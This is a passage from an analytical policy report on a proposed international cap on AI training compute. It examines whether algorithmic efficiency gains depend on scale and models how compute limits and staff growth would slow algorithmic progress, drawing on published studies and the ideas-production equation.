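Some innovations in newer models still seem to have needed little compute. The model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps much of V3's design but adds several upgrades, including Muon, which replaces AdamW in most of the network and makes training faster and more stable. Muon was first tested in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, according to *NorMuon* (2025). One run in that contest, described in *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026), trains 124 million parameters on 3.25 billion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, this takes 2.4×10^18 FLOP, or less than two hours on one H100. More than 4,000 such runs would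 fit within 10^22 FLOP.

Between the contest and DeepSeek-V4, another group scaled Muon up to a model called Moonlight, according to *MuonAll* (2025). Moonlight uses about 3 billion parameters for each token and trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, which comes to 10^23 FLOP, about 40,000 times the small run. The group also had to add weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) and adjust the size of the updates. DeepSeek then used Muon in a run of about 10^25 FLOP. Since then, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has reported a further improvement to Muon, and credits the developers of GLM 5 and Kimi-K3 with confirming its advantage.

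Hyper-connections, another of V4's upgrades, have a similar history. They widen the path that carries information from one layer of a network to the next, and had looked promising in earlier work. But DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many layers, so it added a mathematical constraint to prevent this. Its engineers might not have discovered the problem if they had trained only small models.

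Under MIRI's thresholds alone, without the draft's separate ban on much efficiency research, anyone could have run the small contest in Muon's development, since each run used thousands of times less compute than 10^22 FLOP. Moonlight would have been illegal until the treaty's technical body approved Muon, and the body would have had to decide without the evidence that Moonlight supplied. Such a cap mostly leaves researchers free to find new methods, but makes it harder to learn which ones work in larger models.

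## Check whether efficiency gains depend on scale

The optimizer Muon helped in a tiny training run for a contest and, after some changes, in a run millions of times larger. Other methods help large models a lot but small ones only a little. If most progress came from methods that help mainly at large scale, a cap would slow progress more than the count of past experiments suggests.

Let f(C) be the compute-equivalent gain of a new method over an old one that uses compute C. The new method then produces an equally good model with compute C / f(C). An innovation is scale-invariant if f is about the same at every C, and scale-dependent if f grows with C.

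Scale dependence can mean that developers need large runs to benefit from a method, or that researchers need large runs to discover it. The first can be true without the second. A team might test a method in small models, find that its advantage grows with model size, and conclude that it would be valuable in a run the treaty forbids. The cap would then keep developers from getting that benefit without stopping the research. This would matter a lot if the treaty broke down or someone cheated, because the method would be ready for use.

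### Small gains in small models

Gundlach and colleagues started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss (a measure of next-word error, where lower is better). The largest efficiency gain, 1.87×, came from changing where the network rescales its internal numbers to keep them in a steady range. Using AdamW instead of a simpler way of adjusting the parameters gave 1.67×, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×. The choice of schedule for the size of the adjustments made less than a 5% difference.

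Gundlach and colleagues also found that the gains from separate changes did not multiply. They compared their modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language models before the transformer. Multiplying the gains from each step between the two predicts a total gain of 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. For four changes made to the transformer since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55× and the measured gain was 1.33×. They suggest that modern components work well together, so removing one from a modern model does more harm than lacking it did in an older model. Estimates of algorithmic progress made by multiplying published gains are therefore likely to be too high.

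### How the transformer's lead grows

Next, they trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, none larger than 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results of each design:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α).

The 1.9 is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the rest. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a "retro" transformer without the four changes, and 0.067 for the LSTM.

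The two transformer curves are almost parallel, so the changes since 2017 look scale-invariant. The LSTM's curve is flatter, and it falls further behind as runs grow. To reach a loss of 5.3, an LSTM needs 7.9× as much compute as a transformer. To reach 4.4, it needs 29×. Setting the two curves equal gives

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28,

so each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's lead.

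Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical training compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to transformers improves efficiency by 352×. The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data gives another 3.7×, a figure they calculated from published formulas and did not test. The scale-invariant improvements they include together give 2.6×. These gains multiply to about 3,360×, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations together may give only 20×.

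From 2012 to 2023, efficiency gains averaged 2.1× a year at the 2023 compute budget and 1.3× a year at 10^16 FLOP. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated 2.7× a year, assuming the same gain at every scale.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The largest transformer in the experiments took about 2×10^17 FLOP to train, by the 6 × N × D rule, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves to about 60,000 times as much compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction would put the total gain between 485× and 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year. Better settings for the LSTM could also narrow the gap, since hardly anyone has tried to scale LSTMs up, while developers have spent years learning how to scale transformers.

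Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, although the developers of one recent dataset claim a tenfold gain from data alone. Their study also stops at 2023, so it misses most of the progress in reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

### When runs stop growing

Scale dependence makes the rate of algorithmic progress hard to pin down, because the measured rate depends on the baseline model. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only part of its network for each token, with more compute each year at the historical pace, and nobody invents anything. According to Gundlach and colleagues, its efficiency gain over an LSTM still rises by about 63% a year, because the LSTM does worse by comparison as training runs grow. Its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2×, so progress measured against that baseline is zero.

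If run size stops growing, the 63% drops to zero. Published estimates of algorithmic progress come from years in which training runs grew enormously, so they may include some growth that depends on runs getting larger. That part would disappear as soon as a cap took effect, even if researchers kept inventing at the same pace.

We can use the study's figures to estimate roughly what would remain. At a fixed budget of about 10^22 FLOP, the Chinchilla rule and the smaller improvements multiply to a 9.6× gain from 2017 to 2023, or 1.5× a year. Gundlach and colleagues also quote gains of up to 3× from better data and 1.7× from better ways of splitting text into tokens, but consider them too uncertain to include. Including them would raise the rate to 1.9× a year.

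The transformer was a further, one-time gain, and offsetting it would have taken more than five years of cutting a cap threefold each year. A treaty that lowered its cap threefold every year through this period would have cut too fast in most years, and in 2017 its cap would have been hundreds of times too high.

Scale-dependent methods also bring smaller gains as the compute needed for a capability falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forbidden capability takes 10^25 FLOP and a new method cuts this tenfold, with a gain that grows with compute as C^0.28. A second method whose gain depends on compute in the same way starts from 10^24 FLOP, where it gains only 5.2×. A third starts from 1.9×10^23 FLOP and gains 3.3×. Together they cut the requirement about 170-fold, whereas three scale-invariant methods worth 10× each would cut it 1,000-fold. If future innovations depend on scale as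 the transformer does, a falling cap gets easier to maintain over time.

### Finding a method in a small model

Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on scale would also hinder discovery, since a method that looks modest or even harmful in a small model may turn out to be important in a large one. That could happen, but the transformer is a poor example. Its 7.9× lead appears at a loss it reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, or less than three seconds on one H100. The difference in slope was also visible in small models. The study's final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older type of chip. However, the researchers already knew which designs to compare, which makes the job much easier.

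Small experiments can also mislead. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues proposed a rule, later replaced by Chinchilla's, that put too much extra compute into parameters and too little into data. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models. They also found problems with how Kaplan's team counted parameters and with a training setting the team kept constant when it should have varied with size. Researchers could probably have fixed the last two problems without a larger run.

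Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, address the question more directly. They classify the transformer, mixture-of-experts, multi-query attention and sparse attention as compute-dependent, their term for scale-dependent, and layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention as compute-independent. They then trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2 in two sizes to see how some of these methods affect the compute needed to reach a given loss.

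| Method | What it does | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the network's internal numbers in a steady range | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode word order | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up attention without changing its result | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| The three above combined | | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the finished model runs | 0.67× | 0.93× |
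| Sparse attention | Relates each word to only some earlier words | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that compute-independent methods help even in very small models, which is well supported. They also interpret the rise towards 1 in the last two rows as a sign of compute dependence, but the evidence for that is much weaker. They tested only two model sizes and trained each model for 50,000 steps, while the full-size version needs about 600,000. The combined gain of the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by half between the two sizes, so those methods don't look independent of compute either. The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. The paper lists a lower loss for multi-query and sparse attention than for the baseline, so by its own definition their gains should be at least 1.

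The claim that the largest gains depend on compute rests mainly on the transformer and mixture-of-experts, which the experiments did not test. Sanderson and colleagues estimated those gains from other papers, at 20–50× for the transformer and 7–11× for mixture-of-experts. The 11× figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from mixture-of-experts at 2× at most.

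Henry Josephson, one of the paper's authors, wrote in a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute "to develop and validate". The paper is more cautious and says that researchers may first identify such methods in small experiments.

Critics of the post replied that this is what happened. The transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention all first worked in runs of around 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 can do in about seven hours. Sanderson and colleagues give similar figures for the transformer, whose inventors trained one version with 3.3×10^18 FLOP and a larger one with 2.3×10^19.

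The critics also objected that the experiments at that point tested only one supposedly compute-dependent method, multi-query attention. (The current version of the paper adds sparse attention.) The main benefit of multi-query attention is that trained models run faster. Its inventor reported that it cut the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. An experiment that measures only training can't detect that speedup, and engineers can calculate the memory savings for a large model on paper.

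These objections seem right to me as far as the three famous methods go, but those methods may not be typical.

Large single advances are probably the easiest to notice in a small model, but the later refinements that make them work in current systems may need more compute.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up AI research, argues more broadly against Josephson's view. He says that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few experiments can be as large as the biggest training runs. Josephson replied in the same Epoch AI post that "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to show which methods improve with scale.

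If Josephson is right, the level of the cap matters a great deal. A hundred H100s running for a month perform about 10^23 FLOP, which is below the headline limit of 10^24 in MIRI's draft treaty but ten times the 10^22 limit for methods not on its approved list. Researchers could still run the medium-sized experiments he considers informative under a cap of 10^24, but under a cap of 10^22 they would have to extrapolate further from smaller ones. Nuclear weapons designers similarly came to rely on simulation when they could no longer test.

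### The compute needed for a fixed capability

The 2026 study of 809 models by Mertens and colleagues seems at first to support the view that progress depends on scale. They compared Meta's Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, the best models at the start and end of their period, on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute and scored 2.5 points higher on the scale they use for test scores. More compute added 2.9 points, methods common to all developers added 0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3. GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which subtracted 1.3. So a cap that stopped training runs from growing would remove the main source of progress at the frontier.

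But a falling cap has to keep pace with catch-up progress, and the same study's results on that are very different. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% after correction for guessing and took about 10^23.1 FLOP to train. Nvidia's later Minitron 4B scored 18.0% with 10^21.4 FLOP, which is the 50-fold drop in training compute among major developers. Shared progress and the companies' own techniques contributed about equally to that drop.

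The study's other main figure, shared progress of 7.5×, is an average over developers, but a cap has to constrain the most efficient one. Mertens and colleagues find that some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Even within one company, models near the top of the range are about 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. A cap lowered on a schedule based only on the 7.5× figure would therefore fall too slowly.

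The nearly 8,000-fold drop when small developers are included deserves less weight, because the paper mentions it only in passing, without showing the analysis. Some of the improvement also comes from distillation. Mertens and colleagues list "teacher models" among the advantages a developer may have, and their formula counts only the compute used to train the student. Under a cap, developers would have no better teachers than the large models that already exist.

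These results conflict less with those of Gundlach and colleagues than they seem to. Gundlach and colleagues find slow progress in small models at 10^16 FLOP, about 250,000 times less compute than Minitron took. They find an efficiency gain in the thousands at a 2023 budget close to 10^22 FLOP. Their warning about small scale would therefore apply only after a cap of 10^22 had been lowered very far. They also measure only how well a model predicts text from a fixed dataset, whereas test scores reflect better data, distillation and fine-tuning as well.

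Mertens and colleagues also tested whether extra compute became more valuable over the period, as it should have if new methods favoured large runs. They found no statistically significant change. The data are noisy and cover only two and a half years, but they show no sign that recent progress has been as scale-dependent as the move to transformers. The 50-fold drop is the most relevant of these numbers for setting a falling cap, at least for capabilities that existing models already have.

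### Research aimed at small runs

All of this evidence comes from a period in which developers expected their next run to be larger than the last. Cunningham and colleagues consider what might happen if that expectation changed. Economists usually model capability as

capability = A × T,

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. As an extreme case of dependence on scale, they propose

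capability = min(A, T) × T,

in which better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Suppose T stays at 100 while A rises from 10 to 1,000. In the usual model, capability rises from 1,000 to 100,000. In the extreme model, it stops at 10,000, and further research achieves nothing until someone trains a larger model.

Cunningham and colleagues say that the experiments on LSTMs and transformers show conclusively that the usual model is wrong. That seems too strong, because the curves were fitted to models with fewer than 30 million parameters. They also offer another explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were preparing for large runs. With a lasting limit on compute, researchers would have little reason to look for such methods and no way to confirm that they work. They might instead develop algorithms that make ever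 better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists use the term directed technical change for this tendency of research to move towards whatever is most useful with the resources available.

Some evidence suggests that small runs have room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues state that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. That is fast for a model of modest size, and all of the gain came after the transformer was introduced. But they give no source for the figure and don't say which methods were responsible.

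Lists of important innovations can't show whether efficiency gains depend on scale, because they consist of methods that developers adopted in large models. A technique that works very well at 10^21 FLOP but is useless at 10^25 would be unlikely to appear on them. Academic researchers, though, have worked with a handful of chips for years and had good reason to look for such techniques. If spectacular gains were easy to find at that scale, they would probably have found some. But most of the people and money have been elsewhere, so their record is only weak evidence of what the whole field could do at that scale.

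Redirecting research would also take time. Progress could slow in the first years of a cap, as methods that need large runs stopped producing gains, and then recover as researchers learned what works in small runs. If negotiators measured the slowdown in the first two years and built it into the schedule for the next ten, they could set the cap far too high.

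## Estimate how research speed responds to experiment compute and staff

Every kind of compute cap except a per-run cap can reduce experiment compute or stop it from growing. Economists have a simple equation for how the pace of discovery responds to such changes, and several groups have applied it to AI. Most of the numbers they put into it are educated guesses.

### The ideas-production equation

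The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. A version for AI research is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ.

A is algorithmic efficiency, which triples when the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls to a third. The left side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. E is experiment compute and L is the number of research staff. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

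The exponent α is the weight of staff in research effort. If α is 0, only compute counts.

The exponent λ describes how much faster discovery gets when research effort increases. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of discovery. λ is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter".

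The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, constant effort improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, constant effort improves it by the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g_A ∝ (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ / A^β.

For g_A to stay steady, the top of this fraction has to grow as fast as the bottom. The top grows at λ × [(1−α) × g_E + α × g_L], where g_E and g_L are the growth rates of compute and staff. The bottom grows at β × g_A. Setting them equal gives

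g_A = (λ/β) × [(1−α) × g_E + α × g_L].

These are continuous growth rates, meaning natural logarithms of the yearly factor. Tripling every year is a rate of 1.10, and doubling is 0.69.

So in the long run, the rate of progress is λ/β times a weighted average of the growth rates of compute and staff. A laboratory with huge but constant resources keeps finding improvements, though its percentage gains shrink towards zero.

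The ratio λ/β is the easiest part to estimate because it is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1, since efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, get about 0.95 from OpenAI's spending and staff numbers. When they instead measured effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates were above 1, with very wide ranges.

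Both methods leave out part of the research effort. OpenAI uses ideas from academics, for example, and academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. If Ho and Whitfill could include them, measured effort would grow more slowly and the ratio would be higher. Progress would then slow somewhat less under a cap than the calculations below suggest.

### A model in which only compute counts

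*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the equation with α set to 0, so staff have no effect. It forecasts the time horizon of AI systems, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon of AI systems doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research and training compute also grew exponentially.

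In the model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by efficiency, and efficiency depends on experiment compute alone. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, progress is proportional to that rate, so halving it also halves the growth rates of efficiency and time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the compute-only assumption is contestable. They adopt it because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple. This is reasonable for a forecast, but the model can't be used as evidence on whether compute limits research, because it assumes that compute does. The historical trends don't show whether it does either, because the number of researchers rose steadily along with compute and time horizon.

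They did test one part of the model, using the Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Within each family, the models differ in training compute but share nearly the same methods. The model predicts that plotting time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, will produce straight lines with the same slope. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the groups of results they compared, or 95% after they adjusted for an inefficient balance of parameters and data. The slope of about 0.45 implies that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

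Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, because the lines flatten slightly at the top and there are only two families. The test also covers only how training compute affects a finished model. They don't test whether more experiment compute leads to better methods.

Under OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model projects that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the trend suggests.

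Those delays are too long to use as estimates of how much a cap would slow research, because they also include the effect of smaller training runs. Negotiators already know how large training runs may be under a treaty, so they need to know only how fast the methods would improve.

In an appendix that adds staff to the model, halving compute growth would slow the growth in time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The calculation appears to be mistaken, because it gives staff a weight of 0.67, citing Ho and Whitfill, but in their article 0.67 is the weight of compute. Correcting this would bring the result slightly closer to 50%.

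Staff matter more for algorithmic progress alone. With Ho and Whitfill's numbers, halving the growth of experiment compute lowers the long-run growth rate of efficiency by 38%. Stopping that growth lowers it by 76%, if staff keep growing as before.

### What happens when compute stops growing

The long-run formula doesn't show how quickly progress would slow after a freeze. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this transition because it takes only months when compute is growing fast. After a freeze it takes years, and negotiators have to set the cap for those years.

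Suppose that experiment compute stays constant and staff have no effect. The growth rate then falls only because ideas get harder to find, and the equation has an exact solution:

A(t)/A(0) = (1 + β × g₀ × t)^(1/β),

where g₀ is the growth rate when the freeze begins and t is the number of years since then.

To use this, we need values for λ and β. The developers of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will reach various milestones, estimate that ten times as much experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort. They base this on interviews and surveys. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, λ is about 0.4. If compute and efficiency both grew 3× a year before the freeze, the long-run formula requires β to equal λ, so β is about 0.4 too. Five years then bring

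(1 + 0.4 × 1.10 × 5)^2.5 ≈ 18,

which means that efficiency improves 18-fold instead of 243-fold. By the end of the fifth year, the annual factor has fallen from 3 to about 1.4.

If compute mattered much more, so that ten times the compute made research ten times as fast, λ and β would both be 1. Five years would then bring only a 6.5-fold improvement.

| Years after the freeze | No slowdown | β = 0.4 | β = 1 |
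|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3× | 2.5× | 2.1× |
| 2 | 9× | 4.8× | 3.2× |
| 5 | 243× | 18× | 6.5× |
| 10 | 59,000× | 68× | 12× |

Both versions fit the historical record equally well, because steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β. Choosing between 18× and 6.5× therefore requires evidence about how researchers would respond to having more or less compute.

The slowdown would be gradual. With β at 0.4, the growth rate would take 2.3 years to halve. In the first year, progress would be 2.5× instead of 3×, a difference too small for current methods of measuring algorithmic progress to detect. Inspectors might see no clear slowdown for a year or two, even if the freeze was working as the equation predicts.

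The estimated proportional slowdown depends only on λ and the past growth of compute, not on how fast progress was at the start, because β × g₀ always equals λ × g_E. With the values above, the growth rate after five years is 31% of what it was before the freeze. If efficiency had been improving 10× a year before the freeze, it would improve about 440× over the next five years instead of 100,000×, and would be improving about 2× a year by the end.

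A cut in compute has a more immediate effect. If a treaty removes 90% of experiment compute, research effort falls at once by a factor of 2.5, and the annual efficiency gain drops from 3-fold to about 1.55-fold. If compute then stays at the lower level, efficiency improves about 4.8-fold in five years. But if compute starts growing again, the old pace gradually returns.

### How much does compute matter?

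The value of λ is the weakest part of these calculations. In a debate about chip export controls, one commentator estimated that a fifth of the compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast, if the number and quality of researchers stayed the same. He assumed that research speed rises with the square root of compute, which gives a 2.2× slowdown. He also derived an exponent of 0.43 from a survey for *AI 2027*, which gives a 2.0× slowdown. *AI 2027* is an earlier scenario that involved some of the same forecasters.

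*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) also uses a square root in its model of how an agreement to pause AI might break down, so four times the research compute doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. Gan assumes this relationship for an illustrative scenario, so it shouldn't count as further evidence for the square root.

Ho and Whitfill infer the weight of compute from how companies spend money. A company presumably shifts money between salaries and chips until an extra dollar helps research equally in either place. At that point, the share of the budget that goes to compute equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more compute. They guess that compute takes 59–75% of research budgets and use the middle value, 0.67. The effect on research speed is this value times λ, so it is at most 0.67 if λ is at most 1.

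| Basis of the estimate | Exponent on compute | Effect of five times less compute |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and surveys, AI Futures Model | 0.40 | 1.9× slower |
| Survey for *AI 2027* | 0.43 | 2.0× slower |
| Assumption, Gan | 0.50 | 2.2× slower |
| Spending shares, Ho and Whitfill | At most 0.67 | At most 2.9× slower |
| Assumption that only compute counts, Whitfill and colleagues | At most 1 | At most 5× slower |

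The estimates in the top two rows are close, but they come from overlapping groups of forecasters, so they are not independent. They are also guesses about a situation that few of the forecasters have experienced. Researchers who lost a little compute would presumably drop their least useful experiments, while a larger loss would affect work they cared about. An exponent based on small changes may therefore be too low for a deep cut.

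A post on the forum LessWrong, *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, uses a version of the same equation to study a tenfold cut. The post notes that its model leaves out cases in which researchers have to start again from scratch, which would take much longer with less compute. For this reason too, a real cut would probably slow progress somewhat more than the model predicts.

The spending method has different problems. Leading companies can't always buy as many chips or hire as many good researchers as they want, so their budgets may not reflect what would be most useful. Cunningham and colleagues also note that spending shows only what companies believe about the value of compute.

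An experiment would provide much better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both compute and staff between teams. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they could make with twice the compute, twice the researchers, or both. Any large AI company could run this survey in a week, and it would improve on most of the estimates in the table.

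Until someone does this, an exponent of 0.4 to 0.5 seems a reasonable guess for a moderate loss of compute. The case for a value near 1 depends on assuming that staff hardly matter.

### Why the date of a freeze matters

The AI Futures Model combines a similar equation with staff growth and AI that helps do the research. One of its developers used it to simulate a halt in the growth of both experiment and training compute. The simulation's milestone was an "automated coder", an AI that can fully automate coding.

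With the settings that Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, prefers, the model normally predicts an automated coder in 2030. That date moves to 2039 if compute stops growing at the start of 2027, but only to March 2031 if it stops growing at the start of 2029.

So the earlier freeze turns about three years of waiting into twelve. The later one turns about 1.2 years into 2.2.

Only part of the delay comes from slower research, since the simulation also stops training runs from growing. The same developer roughly estimated that the halt in experiment compute growth caused a slowdown of about 2×, averaged over the period. The total slowdown, including the effect of smaller training runs, was about 4×. The 2× figure is the relevant one for the pace of algorithmic progress under a cap.

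The date matters because a freeze takes away only compute that researchers would have got later. The ideas-production equation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that some goal requires D more years of algorithmic progress at the old pace. After a freeze, it takes

(e^(β × g₀ × D) − 1) / (β × g₀) years.

With β at 0.4 and progress at 3× a year before the freeze, a goal that was 1.2 years away takes 1.6 years, one that was three years away takes 6.2, and one that was six years away takes about 30. Each extra year of distance adds more delay than the one before, which is why Whitfill and colleagues find longer delays for more difficult tasks.

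A freeze in 2029 also has less effect than one in 2027 because it takes away less growth per year. The model's developers expect experiment compute growth to slow from about 3× a year to about 2× by 2030 even without a treaty.

The simulated dates are only rough. The developer used an unreleased version of the model, so outsiders can't easily repeat the run. The main inputs also come from the same interviews and surveys as before. The starting forecast has also changed. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the model, reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If he is right, a freeze at the start of 2027 would begin only about 18 months before that milestone and gain far less than nine years.

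### What growing staff would add

The freeze formula above leaves out staff, whose numbers could keep growing after compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite staff growth of 2–3× a year at leading companies. For OpenAI alone, Ho and Whitfill's figure for the period after the release of ChatGPT is equivalent to 2.3× a year, while Whitfill and colleagues use 1.6×. These figures all count every employee, including sales and legal staff. The number of researchers may have grown more slowly, but companies don't publish it.

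To estimate what extra staff would contribute, we also need their weight in research effort. Ho and Whitfill's spending method gives a weight of about a third. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing models.

The AI Futures developers, using a different method, estimate that 100 times as many people writing code would roughly double research effort. The developer who ran the simulation raised this to 3× to allow for other research staff. That gives an exponent of 0.24 for staff, compared with 0.4 for compute, so staff have a weight of about 37%. The two methods agree quite well, although neither is precise.

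Suppose that before the freeze compute tripled and staff doubled every year, while efficiency improved 3× a year. The exponents just given then require β to be about 0.55 instead of 0.4. It is higher because the same progress now took more inputs, which means that ideas must have been getting harder to find more quickly. If compute stops growing and staff continue to grow, the solution becomes

A(t)/A(0) = [1 + β × g₀ × (e^(s×t) − 1)/s]^(1/β),

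where s is the growth rate of research effort due to extra staff.

| Staff after compute stops growing | Progress over five years | Annual factor at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 13× | 1.3× |
| Growing 1.5× a year | 18× | 1.4× |
| Doubling every year | 24× | 1.6× |

Even with staff doubling every year, progress over five years is about a tenth of the 243× researchers would have achieved without the freeze. The rate of progress eventually settles at about 1.35× a year.

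Staff are unlikely to double every year for five years, because each company would then need 32 times as many researchers, all sharing the same chips. Whitfill and colleagues also point out that the same investment pays for compute and staff, so a slowdown in one may come with a slowdown in the other. But engineers who now prepare and run giant training runs could move to efficiency research, giving it a one-time boost. Progress of 13× to 18× over five years therefore seems more likely than 24×. That averages 1.7× to 1.8× a year, with faster progress at the start.

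These figures apply to human researchers. AI systems that do research could increase the labour supply much faster than hiring can, but they also need chips.

### Is compute or talent the bottleneck?

Limiting compute should slow algorithmic progress less if researchers lack good ideas more than they lack chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in universities and companies and concluded that talent is probably a bigger constraint than compute for most of them.

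Most AI researchers don't work on frontier language models, though, and the survey dates from 2023 at the latest, before much of the recent growth in AI development. The computing needs of the largest models have kept growing fast since then, although CSET had argued that their growth was slowing. The survey is therefore of little use for predicting what would happen at a company like OpenAI.

In the ideas-production equation, extra staff can partly make up for missing compute, and doubling the staff always raises research effort by the same percentage, however little compute each person has. This can't be true without limit, because at some point additional researchers would have no compute to run experiments on.

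*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, tries to measure how easily compute and labour can replace each other, based on how AI companies changed their mix of the two as relative prices changed. In the baseline model, they are strong substitutes, so researchers can make a lot of progress with little compute. In an alternative model, which accounts for experiments getting larger as frontier models grow, they are strong complements, so adding researchers without adding compute achieves almost nothing.

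Whitfill and Wu caution that they had limited data on compute and wages, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. If the alternative model is right, hiring more people after a freeze would hardly help, and progress over five years would stay close to the 13× for constant staff.

But the alternative model also has an implication that favours continued progress. In that model, compute is scarce because frontier experiments keep needing more of it. If training runs grow 5× a year and experiments have to grow with them, a laboratory needs 5× as much compute each year just to run the same number of experiments. Part of the past growth in experiment compute would then have gone into keeping up with larger models, without making research faster.

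A treaty with a falling per-run cap would reverse this. If the cap falls threefold each year and the laboratory keeps the same chips, each year it can run three times as many experiments at the legal limit as the year before. Researchers would no longer need to know whether a method works at 10^26 FLOP, because nobody could legally train a model with that much compute.

So a freeze on compute might slow research much less under a falling cap than the historical growth rates suggest. How much less depends on whether experiments at the legal limit are large enough to show which methods work. The equation doesn't capture this, because it treats a thousand small experiments the same as one large one that uses the same total compute.

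## Allow for AI systems that do the research

The slowdown estimates so far assume that people do the research. A treaty can take away some of their chips, but the researchers remain and can make up for part of the loss. AI systems that write code, run experiments and propose ideas need chips themselves, so as they take over the work, a cut in chips also reduces the labor available for research.

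### Labour that runs on chips

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu describe a laboratory whose AI systems can replace its researchers. Its research labour is

L = H + A × K / c,

where H is the number of human researchers, K is the compute set aside for running AI researchers, c is the compute that one of them needed at the start, and A is the improvement in algorithms since then.

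While people do nearly all the research, a hardware cap reduces only experiments. Once AI systems do most of it, a developer that loses four-fifths of its chips also loses four-fifths of its AI researchers. The commentator who expected a fivefold cut in compute to make algorithmic progress about half as fast with human researchers expects it to make progress about 3.5 times slower under full automation. That raises the exponent on compute from about 0.43 to 0.78. The AI Futures developers' exponents also imply a larger slowdown under automation, since adding their 0.24 for staff to their 0.4 for compute gives 0.64, or a 2.8-fold slowdown. Both estimates are judgements about automated laboratories, which nobody has observed yet.

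A per-run cap restricts only training, so it has no such effect. Existing models can still do research on as many chips as their owners have.

### When labour can replace experiments

How much this matters depends on whether extra labour can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When they are complements, a shortage of one limits how much adding more of the other can help.

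Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of experiment compute, E, and one unit of labour, L, and both matter equally. A standard formula for its research effort is

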